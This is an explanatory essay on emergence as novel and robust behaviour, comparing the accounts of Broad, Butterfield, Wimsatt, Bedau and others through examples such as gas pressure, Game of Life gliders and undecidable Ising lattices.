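# Emergence as novel and robust behaviour, and how it compares with reduction and supervenience

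## What does it mean to call behaviour emergent?

Emergence, in philosophy and the sciences, is the appearance in a large system of properties or behaviour that its parts do not have. People apply the word to the wetness of water, superconductivity, ant colonies, life and the mind. They agree much less about what else it implies, particularly whether complete knowledge of the parts would be enough to explain what the whole does.

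The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* uses the example of a tornado, which consists of air, dust and debris, all made of molecules. No molecule has a funnel, and the funnel does not depend on any particular molecule, since air constantly flows in and out of it. A meteorologist can understand tornadoes rather well without knowing any particle physics.

An iron magnet is a simpler example. Each iron atom is a very small magnet, and in a magnetised bar enough of them point the same way for the bar to pick up a nail. Above about 770 degrees Celsius, the atoms fall out of line and the pull disappears. This temperature is a property of the bar, not of any single iron atom.

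We can describe either system in two ways. A microscopic description lists the state of every part: where each molecule is and how fast it moves, or which way each atom points. A macroscopic description uses a few quantities such as pressure, wind speed or total magnetisation. The English philosopher C. D. Broad borrowed the terms "microscopic" and "macroscopic" from the physicist Hendrik Lorentz. In *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, Broad (1925) calls a property macroscopic if it needs a certain minimum area or volume to exist, as temperature does.

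Each description usually has its own theory, such as quantum mechanics for electrons and thermodynamics for iron bars. In *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience* (2011), the philosopher of physics Jeremy Butterfield calls the bottom theory T_b and the top one T_t. The subscripts also stand for "best" and "tainted", because he wants to cover pairs in which a newer theory has replaced an older one, as relativity replaced Newton's mechanics.

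On most accounts of emergence, an emergent whole must depend on its parts and also be in some way autonomous from them. Someone who thinks the mind is a separate substance denies the dependence, and a thoroughgoing reductionist denies the autonomy, so emergence is meant as a position between them. How much the two conditions conflict depends on how one interprets them. If dependence means only that a tornado consists of molecules, and autonomy only that it would survive an exchange of molecules, both are uncontroversial. Some philosophers require much more, such as causal powers that the parts lack, and then it is far less obvious that one thing can meet both conditions.

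### From Mill to Broad

The modern history of emergence usually starts with John Stuart Mill's *System of Logic* of 1843. In the chapter *Of the Composition of Causes*, Mill asks when we can work out the joint effect of several causes from what each would do alone. We can do so with mechanical forces. If one force drives a body north and another drives it east, the body ends up exactly where it would have been had the forces acted one after the other. Chemistry is different, since water shows no trace of the properties of hydrogen or oxygen, and nobody could work out the taste of sugar of lead by adding up the tastes of its ingredients. Mill called the laws of such combinations heteropathic. He thought them exceptional, and even where they hold, some properties still add up, since a compound weighs as much as its elements. He also thought chemists might yet find general laws relating the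 properties of a compound to those of its elements, and that chemistry could then become deductive.

The critic and philosopher George Henry Lewes introduced the word "emergent" in 1875. In *Resultants and Emergents*, he called an effect a "resultant" if we can trace what each component contributed, as with the orbit of a planet, and an "emergent" if we cannot. His example of an emergent was water. He allowed that a mathematical formula might some day express the hidden process, but "till then we must regard the water as an emergent". On this usage, whether an effect is emergent depends partly on what we know, and water would stop being an emergent if chemists found the formula.

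Broad wanted to define emergence so that ignorance alone could not make a property emergent. He considered a whole made of parts A, B and C in an arrangement R, written R(A, B, C). By his definition of emergence, nobody could deduce the whole's characteristic properties, even in theory, from the most complete knowledge of A, B and C in isolation or in other wholes that lack the arrangement R.

Broad's definition mentions other wholes because, he argued, knowledge of the parts in isolation is never enough, even in the simplest cases. Suppose we know how much water each of two taps delivers per minute when it runs alone. We can't conclude that both together will deliver the sum, since they may share a pipe. We also need a law for how the separate contributions combine, and we get such laws by studying other combinations. This works for machines. Someone who has never seen a clock can predict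 what one will do if he has learnt about springs, wheels and rigid bodies elsewhere. As far as Broad could tell in 1925, it did not work for silver chloride. However long we studied silver, chlorine and all their other compounds, we would still have to examine silver chloride itself to find out how it behaves.

Yet Broad thought the parts of silver chloride completely determine the whole. Wherever silver and chlorine stand in the right proportions and relations, he wrote, the properties of silver chloride are there, and they occur nowhere else. Still, one cannot deduce the whole from the parts, and much of the later argument about emergence concerns this gap between determination and deduction. Broad offered no conclusive example of emergence, saying it was still controversial whether his theory applied to anything.

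### Decline and revival

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergence* gives the usual account of what happened next, in which scientific advances undermined emergentism. Quantum mechanics explained chemical bonding from the late 1920s, and molecular biology later did something similar for the processes of life, so the emergentists lost their favourite examples. The philosopher Brian McLaughlin gave the most influential version of this account in 1992, and added that emergentism had contained no philosophical mistake.

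Hilbert and Sartenaer (2025), in *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism*, think that philosophers brought the movement down and that McLaughlin was wrong about the cause. Critics in the 1920s had already posed a dilemma: if emergent things depend strictly on their basis, they are nothing extra, and if they do not, the emergentist is a dualist. Others objected that we learn the laws of motion from experience, just as we learn those of chemistry, so Broad had no grounds for treating clocks and compounds differently. The logical empiricists, who hoped to unify the sciences by analysing their language, then made the doctrine look disreputable.

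The complaint about experience is weaker than it looks, because Broad himself said that we know only by experiment how forces combine. He was contrasting one law that covers every mechanical system with a law that covers a single compound. Both explanations of the history may be partly right. A hostile climate could well explain why philosophers stopped calling themselves emergentists. But Broad had tied emergence to the impossibility of a deduction, and chemistry was no longer a promising place to look for emergence once physicists could calculate the bond between two hydrogen atoms.

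Interest in emergence returned in the 1960s and 1970s, partly through the philosophy of mind and partly through the study of complex systems. Among physicists, the central text is *More Is Different* (1972), a short article by Philip Anderson, who worked on solids. Anderson fully accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same fundamental laws, but he rejected what he called the "constructionist" hypothesis, that one could start from those laws and reconstruct the world. He thought this hypothesis broke down in the face of scale and complexity.

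Anderson's simplest illustration is a series of molecules of growing size. Ammonia is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The laws of quantum mechanics do not favour this pyramid over the same pyramid turned inside out, and the nitrogen tunnels back and forth through the base some thirty billion times a second. A truly stationary state is an equal mixture of both shapes, as symmetrical as the laws. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, inverts at a tenth of that rate. Nobody has observed a measurable rate for phosphorus trifluoride, though in theory it must invert eventually. A sugar molecule, with about forty atoms, stays left-handed or right-handed. In some crystals the lopsidedness would last longer than the present age of the universe. The same laws apply throughout, but a physicist who described such a crystal by its symmetrical stationary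 state would miss its lopsided structure. Anderson also warned that physicists had every fundamental law they needed to explain superconductivity thirty years before they managed to explain it.

The particle physicist Steven Weinberg replied in a lecture while the United States Congress was deciding whether to spend 4.4 billion dollars on a particle accelerator, the Superconducting Supercollider. Anderson was among the expert witnesses against it. In *Newtonianism, reductionism and the art of congressional testimony*, Weinberg (1987) conceded that new concepts emerge at higher levels. A computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would produce a mountain of tape, he said, and one would not know how to find turbulence or temperature in it. But he argued that if we keep asking why the laws at those levels are true, the explanations lead down to the very small and seem to converge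 there. He called this convergence "objective reductionism" and took it to be a fact about nature, whatever scientists choose to work on.

Anderson and Weinberg both accepted that the same laws hold at every level and that higher levels need new concepts. They disagreed mostly about the word "fundamental". Weinberg reserved it for the level where explanations end, while Anderson held that research on the behaviour of large aggregates is as fundamental as any other.

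### Novel and robust, compared with what?

Butterfield set out to reconcile these two camps, and the title of his second paper plays on Anderson's. In both papers he takes emergence to be behaviour that is novel and robust relative to some comparison class. "Novel" means roughly that one cannot define the behaviour in terms of the comparison class, or that it has features, perhaps striking ones, that the class lacks. "Robust" means roughly that the behaviour stays the same under various choices of the comparison class or assumptions about it.

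The definition needs a comparison class, which is whatever we compare the behaviour with, because behaviour can be new only relative to something else. *Less is Different* (Butterfield, 2011) uses two kinds of comparison class. In the more familiar kind, the system is a composite and the comparison class is its parts. For example, we compare the iron bar with single iron atoms, and the tornado with molecules of air.

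The other version needs a sequence of systems in which some number N, often the number of particles, goes to infinity. The system at the limit is the candidate for emergence, and the finite systems in the sequence are the comparison class. For example, we can draw a regular triangle, square, pentagon and so on inside the same circle, which is the limit of the sequence. Every polygon has corners and the circle has none, so in that respect the circle is new. We also reach the same circle if we start from the square and keep doubling the number of sides. Perhaps nobody would call a circle emergent, but the example shows the form of the comparison.

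It matters which version an author has in mind, because the iron bar has a different role in each. If the bar is compared with its atoms, its behaviour may be new. If the comparison is instead with a sequence of larger and larger finite magnets, every real bar belongs to the comparison class, and it is an infinite magnet whose behaviour may be new.

Broad's definition also has a comparison class, although he did not use the term. It consists of the parts in isolation and in other wholes. If it included only the parts in isolation, every composite system, even a clock, would be emergent by his own argument about the taps.

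Butterfield admits that his definition leaves room for dispute about which comparison class is appropriate and how much variation behaviour must survive to count as robust. People may also differ over what strikes them as new. He doubts that "emergence" has a single best meaning, and he deliberately chooses a middling one. It is broader than definitions tied to a particular scientific idea, such as cellular automata (grids of cells that change by simple rules), but narrower than those that cover every case in which a scientist finds a good set of variables for a problem. Other authors require less. In *Emergence*, a long survey of the sciences, the physicist Ross McKenzie (2025) defines emergence by novelty alone. He counts the shine of gold as emergent because a single gold atom does not shine. He considers it an open question whether any other feature associated with emergence, such as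 irreducibility, is necessary or sufficient for novelty.

### Some neighbouring terms

In this report, reduction means deducing the top theory T_t from the bottom theory T_b with the help of added definitions. Philosophers then say that T_t reduces to T_b. Physicists tend to use the phrase in the opposite direction. They say that relativity "reduces to" Newton's mechanics when the speed of light goes to infinity, and by "reduces" they mean something like "simplifies".

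Higher-level properties supervene on lower-level ones if they cannot differ without some difference at the lower level. The lower-level properties then determine the higher-level ones, but need not provide a definition of them. Silver chloride, as Broad understood it, supervenes on its elements in this sense.

In metaphysics, weak emergence is emergence compatible with physicalism, the thesis that fundamental physical phenomena wholly constitute and determine everything in nature. Strong emergence is incompatible with physicalism because it adds fundamentally new powers or laws. Some authors instead use "weak" for behaviour that is merely unpredictable or unexpected given what we know of the parts.

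People can disagree about whether a behaviour is emergent while agreeing about everything else, because they use the word in different senses. Suppose a physicist deduces from the quantum mechanics of iron the temperature at which a magnet loses its magnetism. Under Broad's definition, that behaviour was never emergent. Under McKenzie's, it is emergent, since single atoms have no such temperature. Under Butterfield's, it may well be emergent, if it is also robust. If "emergent" means "unexpected", the answer depends on whose expectations are meant. People using any of these four senses could accept the same calculation, and Butterfield attributes some of the heat in the debate to differences of this kind. Whether the deduction can actually be done is a separate question that the choice of definition doesn't settle.

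## When is macroscopic behaviour novel?

In discussions of emergence, "novel" has at least four meanings. It can mean that no part has the property, that it is more than the sum of what the parts contribute, that the bottom theory has no terms to define it, or that nobody can predict it from the bottom theory. Some philosophers mean that the property has new causal powers, which is a stronger requirement. Three examples show how far these meanings differ: the mass of the gas in a bottle, the pressure of the same gas, and a small moving pattern called a glider.

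The glider is a pattern in the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. The game runs on an endless grid of square cells, each either alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive. All other cells die or stay dead. A glider starts as three living cells in a row, a fourth directly above the right-hand one, and a fifth diagonally above the fourth, to its left. After four steps, the same shape reappears one cell further along the diagonal.

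### Properties that no part has

On the simplest reading, a property of the whole is novel if no part has it. "Property" here must mean a kind of property, such as weight, rather than a specific value, or every total would be novel. Two grams of gas don't have a novel weight, because every molecule weighs something, even though none weighs two grams. Pressure is novel because it is the average force per unit area that molecules exert as they bounce off a wall, and a molecule alone in empty space has none. The glider's motion is also novel, since the cells stay where they are and only switch between alive and dead.

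In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* (2002), the philosopher Mark Bedau calls a property nominally emergent if a whole can have it but its parts cannot. He finds this category too broad. For example, being a circle is nominally emergent from a set of points, because no point has a shape. Yet anyone who knows that the points all lie at the same distance from a centre can see at once that they form a circle.

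The statistician Cosma Shalizi makes a similar complaint in *Emergent Properties* (2025), an entry in an online notebook. If a property is emergent whenever no single part has it, which is the weakest sense of the word, then emergence is everywhere and nobody has a reason to argue about it. The volume, pressure and temperature of a gas are all emergent in this sense, and so is the number of molecules in it. But these properties depend on the molecules, and physicists can explain them completely and predict them well in advance, so a reductionist can grant that they are emergent without conceding anything. By contrast, the physicists John Wheeler and Kenneth Ford, quoted in B. L. Hu's *Emergence: Key Physical Issues for Deeper Philosophical Inquiries* (2012), chose pressure and temperature to illustrate how a large number of units becomes more than their sum.

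McKenzie defines emergence by novelty alone, but tries to exclude trivial cases. McKenzie says that volume, mass, charge and number of atoms are not emergent, because the value for the whole is the sum of the values for the parts. That works for mass, but less well for the volume of a gas, since the molecules in a room fill only about a thousandth of it. The volume of the air is a sum only if the parts are regions of the room. Pressure, which is not on the list, is not a sum even over regions, because the air in each half of a room has the same pressure as the air in the whole room. By the wording of the definition, then, pressure should be emergent.

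McKenzie also mentions an alternative definition, by which an emergent property occurs in some states of a system but not when the states of its parts are random, as they are at high temperature. This excludes pressure, since a hot gas has it too, but it compares two states of the same whole instead of comparing the whole with its parts. McKenzie adds that novelty is absent from gases and liquids, which differ only in degree, since a gas can become a liquid along a path of pressures and temperatures on which nothing changes suddenly. But wetness, one of the survey's opening examples of emergence, is a property of liquid water. It is new compared with water's molecules, but apparently not compared with steam. The alternative definition therefore avoids Shalizi's objection only by changing what the system is compared with, and it loses an example that most people would want to keep.

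### More than a sum

The best-known test for excluding properties that are merely sums comes from the philosopher of biology William Wimsatt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he was an early proponent of the idea that emergence is a failure of "aggregativity". He listed conditions for aggregativity in *The Ontology of Complex Systems* (1994) and reduced them to four in *Aggregativity* (1997).

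An aggregative property stays the same if we rearrange the parts, exchange them for others of the same kind, or take the system apart and put it together again. If we add or remove parts, it changes at most in amount. The parts' contributions are also linear, meaning that no part strengthens or weakens what another contributes. A property that fails any of these conditions depends on how the parts are organised, and Wimsatt counts it as emergent.

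The mass of a gas meets all four of Wimsatt's conditions, or very nearly. As McKenzie notes, mass is slightly non-additive because, by Einstein's equation E = mc², the energy that binds particles together affects the total. A helium nucleus weighs about 0.75 per cent less than the two protons and two neutrons in it, so on a strict reading of the conditions its mass is emergent.

Pressure is more complicated. Suppose N molecules with masses m₁ to m_N and speeds v₁ to v_N fly around a box of volume V and never affect one another. Their average pressure on the walls is

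p = (m₁v₁² + m₂v₂² + … + m_Nv_N²) / 3V.

The formula has one term for each molecule, equal to the average pressure that molecule would exert if it were alone in the box. We can swap molecules, add more, or take them out and put them back, and the contributions still add up. In this idealised gas, pressure is as aggregative as mass. Even a single molecule has a pressure of its own, provided we think of it as being in a box rather than in empty space.

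If we slide a partition into the middle of the box, however, each half has the full pressure p, so the two pressures add up to 2p rather than p. Pressure is therefore a sum over molecules but not over regions. Wimsatt points out that whether a property is a sum can depend on how we divide up the system. Real molecules also attract each other slightly, so the rest of the gas pulls back on those near a wall and they hit it less hard. This breaks linearity, and the sum is only an approximation. Wimsatt (2006) later warned that approximations can make a property seem more aggregative than it is.

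The glider clearly fails the test. If we swap one of its living cells with a dead neighbour, we usually no longer have a glider. If we remove the top cell, the remaining four turn within three steps into a ring of six cells that never changes, rather than into a smaller or slower glider.

This reading answers Shalizi's complaint better than the simplest one does, because it excludes mass and, in the idealised case, pressure. But it still counts many properties as emergent. A clock stops if we shuffle its wheels, so timekeeping is emergent in Wimsatt's sense, even though Broad's standard example of something non-emergent was a clock. Wimsatt accepts this. He says that most scientists call a property emergent if it depends on how the parts are organised, and that they see no conflict between that and reduction.

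### Definitions in the terms of the bottom theory

Butterfield's first test of novelty is that we cannot define the behaviour in terms of the comparison class. This test is demanding, and none of the three examples obviously meets it. The mass of a gas is by definition the sum of the molecules' masses. The formula for pressure can serve as a definition of the pressure of an idealised gas. A glider can have sixteen arrangements on the grid, four for each of the four diagonal directions it can travel in, so we can define "glider" by listing these arrangements and adding that the cells around them are dead.

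All of these definitions use sums, lists and spatial relations as well as terms for single parts. If we allow only terms that describe one molecule at a time, we can't define even total mass. Shalizi makes the same point about deduction. If "properties of the parts" excludes the relations between them, then pressure and volume can't be deduced from those properties, which is not a problem. If it includes relations, a real case of emergence would refute universal reductionism. But Shalizi doesn't see how anyone could establish such a case, since our failure to deduce a property so far shows only that it may be emergent.

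Whether a property has a finite definition can depend on the logic we allow. Some patterns in the Game of Life, for example, grow for ever. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) defines this indefinite growth as an infinite list of alternatives, each of which is a complete history of the grid. The list contains the histories in which, for every whole number n, there is a time when more than n cells are alive. This condition takes one line to write in a language that has the phrases "for every number" and "there is a time", but the definition would be infinitely long in a language that has only names for particular cells at particular times.

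Calling behaviour novel because it is undefinable therefore means little until we know which language is meant. Physicists normally use all the mathematics they can get, and with it they can define most macroscopic quantities they work with. Perhaps for this reason, Butterfield also counts features as novel when the comparison class merely lacks them. In his main examples from physics, taking a limit produces such features.

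### Behaviour that only a simulation reveals

Many people who call emergent behaviour unpredictable mean that nobody predicted it before it was observed. McKenzie calls this historical prediction and distinguishes it from logical prediction, which is deducing the behaviour from the parts and their interactions. Experimenters discovered superconductivity unexpectedly, before there was a theory of it. Theorists predicted that a dilute gas of atoms could form a Bose–Einstein condensate, in which a large share of the atoms occupy the same quantum state, before experimenters made one. It would be odd to call only superconductivity emergent because of this difference in timing. Shalizi objects that emergence would then depend on what we happened to notice first.

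Bedau wanted a kind of unpredictability that does not depend on the history of science. He called a macroscopic state weakly emergent if one can derive it from the system's microscopic rules and external conditions, "but only by simulation". (This is narrower than the usual sense of "weak emergence", which covers any emergence compatible with physicalism.) Simulating a system means applying the rules to every part, step after step, up to the time of interest, so the work grows in proportion to how far ahead one wants to look. Many derivations in science are much shorter. For example, an astronomer who treats a planet and its sun as an isolated pair can use a formula to find the planet's position a thousand years from now without working through the years in between.

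Whether behaviour is weakly emergent depends on whether a shorter derivation exists, even if nobody has found it. Bedau imagines a calculator that is vastly faster than any human and never makes a mistake, but would still have to go through the steps one by one. If a new Newton discovered a shortcut, we would learn that the behaviour had never been weakly emergent. For Lewes, by contrast, such a discovery would end the emergence. Bedau acknowledges that he also differs from Broad, who required that no deduction be possible, because a simulation is itself a deduction from the microscopic rules.

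The glider is a good test of this account because we can follow it by hand. In the table, rows are numbered from the top and columns from the left.

| Step | Living cells (row, column) |
|---|---|
| 0 | (1,2) (2,3) (3,1) (3,2) (3,3) |
| 1 | (2,1) (2,3) (3,2) (3,3) (4,2) |
| 2 | (2,3) (3,1) (3,3) (4,2) (4,3) |
| 3 | (2,2) (3,3) (3,4) (4,2) (4,3) |
| 4 | (2,3) (3,4) (4,2) (4,3) (4,4) |

In the first step, cells (1,2) and (3,1) die, because each has only one living neighbour. The dead cells (2,1) and (4,2) each have three, so they come alive. Two cells also die and two come alive at every later step. At step 4 each living cell lies one row down and one column to the right of a cell that was alive at step 0.

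After the first four steps, we no longer need to simulate the glider. The rule is the same everywhere on the grid and at all times, so whatever happened in those steps must happen again in the next four, one cell further down and to the right. After 4k steps the glider has moved k cells down and k cells to the right, as long as nothing gets in its way. The motion of a lone glider is therefore not weakly emergent. Bedau says the same of the simple patterns in his paper, whose behaviour one can derive indefinitely far into the future.

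This makes the glider less novel only if novelty means that there is no shortcut. The cells still don't move, and the glider still fails Wimsatt's conditions. The shortcut also relies on the glider, because we find it only when we treat five cells as one thing that has changed its place. Gliders are useful because they are predictable. Conway proved that one can build a universal computer in the Game of Life, and the construction uses streams of gliders as signals, which requires knowing where a glider will be next. A definition of novelty that excludes the glider because it is so regular leaves out one of the clearest cases of something new at the higher level. Bedau's test seems to pick out a different property, which novel behaviour sometimes has.

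Other behaviour on the same grid seems to pass the test. The R pentomino also consists of five living cells, but it throws out gliders and debris in every direction, and one cannot tell by looking at it whether it will stop growing. People ran it and found that it settles down after 1,103 steps, in a region of 51 by 109 cells. Bedau also asks whether a random starting pattern will produce a glider within a hundred steps. In one of his two examples a glider was appearing by step 26, while the other still had none at step 115. Most random patterns produce gliders quickly, and one can measure how often by running many of them, but Bedau does not count an inference from this observed statistical law as a derivation from the rules.

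Bedau makes the same distinction with a variant of the game in which a living cell survives only if exactly three of its neighbours are alive. Every starting pattern Bedau describes soon shrinks to a few isolated shapes that stay still or blink. Anyone who has seen this a few times can predict the general outcome with confidence, but one has to run the game to find out exactly which shapes will be left. Both outcomes are macroscopic facts about the same grid, so it matters which one we call unpredictable.

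The evidence for these examples is incomplete. Bedau admits that he knows of no proof that predicting the R pentomino's fate requires a simulation, and relies on the fact that nobody has found another way. He also appeals to Alan Turing's theorem that no algorithm can tell for every computer program whether it will eventually halt. Since the Game of Life can contain any computer, no algorithm can tell for every starting pattern whether it will ever settle down. But the theorem only rules out an algorithm that works for every pattern. It implies nothing about the R pentomino in particular, and a finite calculation has already settled that pattern's fate.

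A second difficulty is that the definition is too broad. For all we know, countless arbitrary facts about random debris on the grid can be derived only by simulation. Bedau accepts this, and adds that even a knife's ability to slice bread might be weakly emergent from its molecules. He thinks weak emergence is the rule in nature and that science has to find the interesting cases. Nora Berenstain's *Strengthening Weak Emergence* instead adds a requirement that the macroscopic states be compressible, meaning that they can be described more briefly than by listing them all. This would exclude patternless debris. The lone glider would still be excluded, even though its path is highly compressible, because Berenstain keeps Bedau's condition as well. *Setting the Demons Loose*, published in *Philosophy of Science*, goes further and argues that the absence of a computational shortcut guarantees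 neither unpredictability nor emergence.

### Quantities that no algorithm can compute

Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008), in *More Really is Different*, proved that no general method of calculation exists for one family of infinite systems. These systems are Ising lattices, which physicists use as simple models of magnets. Each point of a square grid carries a "spin" with the value 0 or 1, and the energy depends on the values of neighbouring spins. The same block of interactions repeats across the grid. A magnetic field fixes the spins along one edge, and the whole lattice is in a state of lowest energy.

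The proof turns such a lattice into a computer. A later paper, *Encoding Universal Computation in the Ground States of Ising Lattices* (2012) by Gu and Perales, gives a simple example of a component. Two spins a and b have the energy a + b − 2ab, which is 0 if the spins are equal and 1 if they differ. At lowest energy, b is therefore a copy of a, and the pair acts as a wire. Slightly larger groups of spins act as logic gates in the same way. Enough of these components can be arranged so that each row of blocks computes the next step of a cellular automaton from the row before. The spins along the edge encode the starting pattern, and at lowest energy the whole lattice contains the automaton's entire history, with one direction in space representing time.

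Gu and colleagues then added "magnifier" blocks, large groups of spins that are all 0 or all 1 depending on a single cell of the automaton. These blocks make the magnetisation of the lattice (the share of spins with the value 1) depend almost entirely on how many of the automaton's cells are alive on average. That number can depend on what a computer inside the automaton eventually does. An algorithm that could calculate the magnetisation of every such lattice would therefore solve problems that Turing and later logicians proved no algorithm can solve. The same holds for several other quantities, including the correlation length, the distance over which spins tend to have the same value.

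The magnetisation of many individual lattices is easy to calculate, but no single procedure can calculate it for every lattice. Following the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, Gu and colleagues conclude that any fixed set of axioms must leave the magnetisation of at least one lattice unsettled. If the axioms were enough to prove the correct magnetisation of every lattice, a computer could go through all possible proofs in order until it found the right one, and this would be a procedure that works for every lattice.

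Gu and colleagues conclude that even a "theory of everything" might not be enough to derive all macroscopic laws. Their result is an interesting argument about novelty, partly because magnetisation looks so ordinary on the other readings. It is an average over single spins, so we can define it in the terms of the bottom theory and calculate it by counting once we know the spins' values. The interactions and the field at the edge together also determine the outcome, as Broad thought silver and chlorine determine silver chloride. We lack only a general method for deriving the outcome from the interactions.

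The result covers only lattices that the researchers specially designed, at their lowest energy. They expected it to extend to lattices at ordinary temperatures but did not prove this. They also speculated that physicists may have no formula for the three-dimensional Ising model because none exists. Later researchers also found undecidable questions about infinite quantum systems. *Undecidable Problems in Quantum Field Theory* (2022) describes one from 2015, the question of whether a system of quantum spins has a gap between its lowest energy and the energies above it.

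Every real magnet is finite, and undecidability does not arise for a finite lattice because it has finitely many states. A ten-by-ten square of spins has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, about 10³⁰. That is too many to check one at a time, but a program that goes through the lattice row by row can find the lowest energy almost instantly. Gu and Perales gave a new proof of an older result, that deciding whether a finite lattice has a state below a given energy is NP-complete. A method that did this in time polynomial in the number of spins would give a fast way to solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists think that no such method exists, but this conjecture, P ≠ NP, remained open in early December 2026.

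The general problem for finite magnets is provably as hard as any in its class, but the claim that this class is hard is only a conjecture. The theorem about infinite lattices rests on Turing's proof and needs no conjecture. Neither result implies that the magnetisation of any actual piece of iron is underivable.

### Surprise and the comparison class

If novelty meant surprise, it would depend on the observer and fade as the behaviour became familiar. McKenzie treats surprise as subjective, since the same result may astonish one person and not another, and Bedau sets aside accounts of emergence that rely on it. Butterfield's account of novelty is slightly subjective because it counts striking features as novel.

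Little else in the four readings depends on anybody's expectations. A molecule in empty space has no pressure, the energy of a real gas is not exactly the sum of its parts' energies, and a shortcut for predicting the R pentomino's fate either exists or doesn't. But such questions have an answer only after we choose whether the parts of a gas are molecules or regions, whether to consider a molecule in a box or in empty space, and which language a definition may use. After that, the answer depends on the system, even if nobody knows the answer.

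These choices help to fix the comparison class, and some disagreements end once people make them explicit. Whether wetness is novel depends on whether we compare liquid water with single molecules or with steam, and both answers can be correct. Someone who says that magnetisation is incomputable may be talking about an infinite lattice, while someone who says that a computer can always work it out may be talking about a finite one. But fixing the comparison class does not settle what "novel" means. Two physicists may agree to compare a gas with single molecules in empty space and still disagree about whether its pressure is novel. One says it is, because no such molecule has a pressure. The other says it isn't, because a formula gives the pressure by adding up each molecule's contribution.

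## When is macroscopic behaviour robust?

Butterfield's second requirement for emergence is robustness, meaning that the behaviour stays the same under different choices of the comparison class or different assumptions about it. For the gas in a bottle, the comparison class is its molecules, which keep changing places and speeds while the pressure on the glass stays the same. The pressure would also stay very nearly the same if we replaced all the nitrogen molecules with an equal number of argon atoms at the same temperature. Behaviour that survives one kind of change may not survive another, so we need to specify what varies when we claim that behaviour is robust.

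### What can vary

The mildest change is to the microstate, the exact state of every part at one moment. Each molecule of air collides with others several billion times a second, yet the relation between the air's pressure, volume and temperature still holds. Often we don't know the microstate, so we vary our assumptions about it instead. For example, a roulette ball lands on red and black about equally often under a wide range of assumptions about how hard the croupier spins the wheel.

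Some behaviour survives a larger change, that of the material itself. McKenzie points out that metals with very different crystal structures and chemical compositions become superconductors, which carry electric current without resistance. In the simplest superconductors, adding non-magnetic impurity atoms does not affect their superconductivity. In other cases, only part of the behaviour carries over. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of both water and oil, as the philosopher James Woodward (2023) notes in *Batter(man)ing Fundamentalism*, but each liquid has its own viscosity, which we have to measure or calculate from molecular physics.

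Macroscopic behaviour can also be robust to a change in the microscopic laws. McKenzie writes that for a gas of weakly interacting particles, statistical mechanics gives the same equation of state and the same heat capacity whether the particles are classical or quantum. Woodward, however, cites heat capacities as a failure of the classical theory of dilute gases. Each is right about some gases. An argon atom can only move from place to place, and both theories give a heat capacity of 3/2 k per atom at constant volume, where k is Boltzmann's constant. A nitrogen molecule can also rotate and vibrate. Classical physics then predicts 7/2 k per molecule, but the measured value at room temperature is about 5/2 k, because quantum mechanics almost entirely suppresses the vibration. The pressure of nitrogen is therefore robust under this change of laws, but its heat capacity is not.

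Even the pressure is robust only if we hold much else fixed. Robertson (2021), in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn't physics matter more?*, points out that matter would not be stable if it obeyed classical laws throughout. There would be no atoms, and so no gas for thermodynamics to describe. When we compare classical and quantum gases, we assume stable particles and change only their laws of motion.

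Finally, we can keep the system as it is and change the coarse-graining, which is the way we group or average the microscopic details. To define the density of air at a point, we count the molecules in a small cube around it and divide by the cube's volume. A cube with sides of a thousandth of a millimetre holds about 25 million molecules, and random motion changes that number by about 0.02 per cent. Cubes with sides of a millimetre or a centimetre give practically the same density. A cube with sides of a hundred-thousandth of a millimetre holds only about 25 molecules, and the count fluctuates by 20 per cent. A cube a kilometre across is too large, because it mixes thick air with thinner air from higher up. Density is robust between these extremes, and if it changed with every choice of cube, it would be hard to regard as a property of the air.

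### Multiple realisability and universality

Philosophers call a macroscopic property multiply realisable if many different microscopic arrangements can produce it, and some have used this to argue against reduction. Physicists call a similar idea "universality". Their standard example concerns critical points. If we heat water and its vapour together in a sealed vessel, their densities approach each other and become equal at a critical temperature T_c. Just below T_c, the difference is proportional to (T_c − T)^β, where T is the temperature and β is a fixed number. The magnetisation of a magnet also vanishes as a power of T_c − T. In magnets whose atoms can point only up or down, β is about 0.33, the same as for water.

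Butterfield (2014), in *Reduction, Emergence and Renormalization*, takes universality to be essentially multiple realisability. He adds that physicists had the idea before they had the renormalization group, the method they now use to work out which microscopic details matter at large scales. Crowther's *Appearing Out of Nowhere* (2014) cites Paul Mainwood's objection that physicists don't use the word so broadly. A pendulum's period doesn't depend on the bob's microscopic composition, yet nobody normally calls this universality. Crowther therefore reserves the word for properties that the renormalization group seems able to explain, and Franklin (2018) uses it for the similar behaviour of diverse systems near a critical point. In this narrower sense, universality is a special case of robustness under changes of material.

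Woodward distinguishes comparing microstates of one system from comparing different systems, such as a gas and a magnet. A gas passes from one microstate to another by itself as its molecules change speed, but no physical process turns a gas into a magnet, and the two are related only mathematically. He thinks physicists tend to reserve "universality" for the second kind of comparison, while assuming that each system is also stable under its own internal changes.

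Multiple realisability doesn't guarantee that macroscopic behaviour is stable under small disturbances. Woodward imagines that the generalisations of everyday psychology, about how beliefs and desires lead to action, hold in both human brains and the silicon brains of Martians, but only if each brain's wiring and chemistry are exactly right. Any small disturbance makes them fail. Two very different materials would then produce the same behaviour, but it would be fragile in both. In real brains, neurons fire erratically and some die, yet people go on thinking in much the same way. Batterman (2017) argues in *Universality and RG Explanations* that universality implies this kind of stability, and that the stability itself needs an explanation.

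### Screening off

Robustness under changes of microstate has an exact version in terms of probability. A macrostate screens off the microstates that belong to it if, once we know the macrostate, further microscopic detail doesn't change our prediction of the next macrostate:

P(next macrostate | macrostate, microstate) = P(next macrostate | macrostate).

Here P(X | Y) means the probability of X given Y.

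Suppose a system has four microstates. Two of them, a1 and a2, make up the macrostate A, and the other two, b1 and b2, make up B. From either a1 or a2, the system goes to B at the next step with probability 0.2. Someone who knows only that the system is in A will predict B with probability 0.2, and learning that it is in a1 wouldn't change that prediction, so A screens off the microstate. This holds even if the system, when it enters B, always goes from a1 to b1 and from a2 to b2, because we are only predicting whether it will be in B at the next step. To predict further ahead from the macrostate alone, we would also want b1 and b2 to have equal chances of returning to A.

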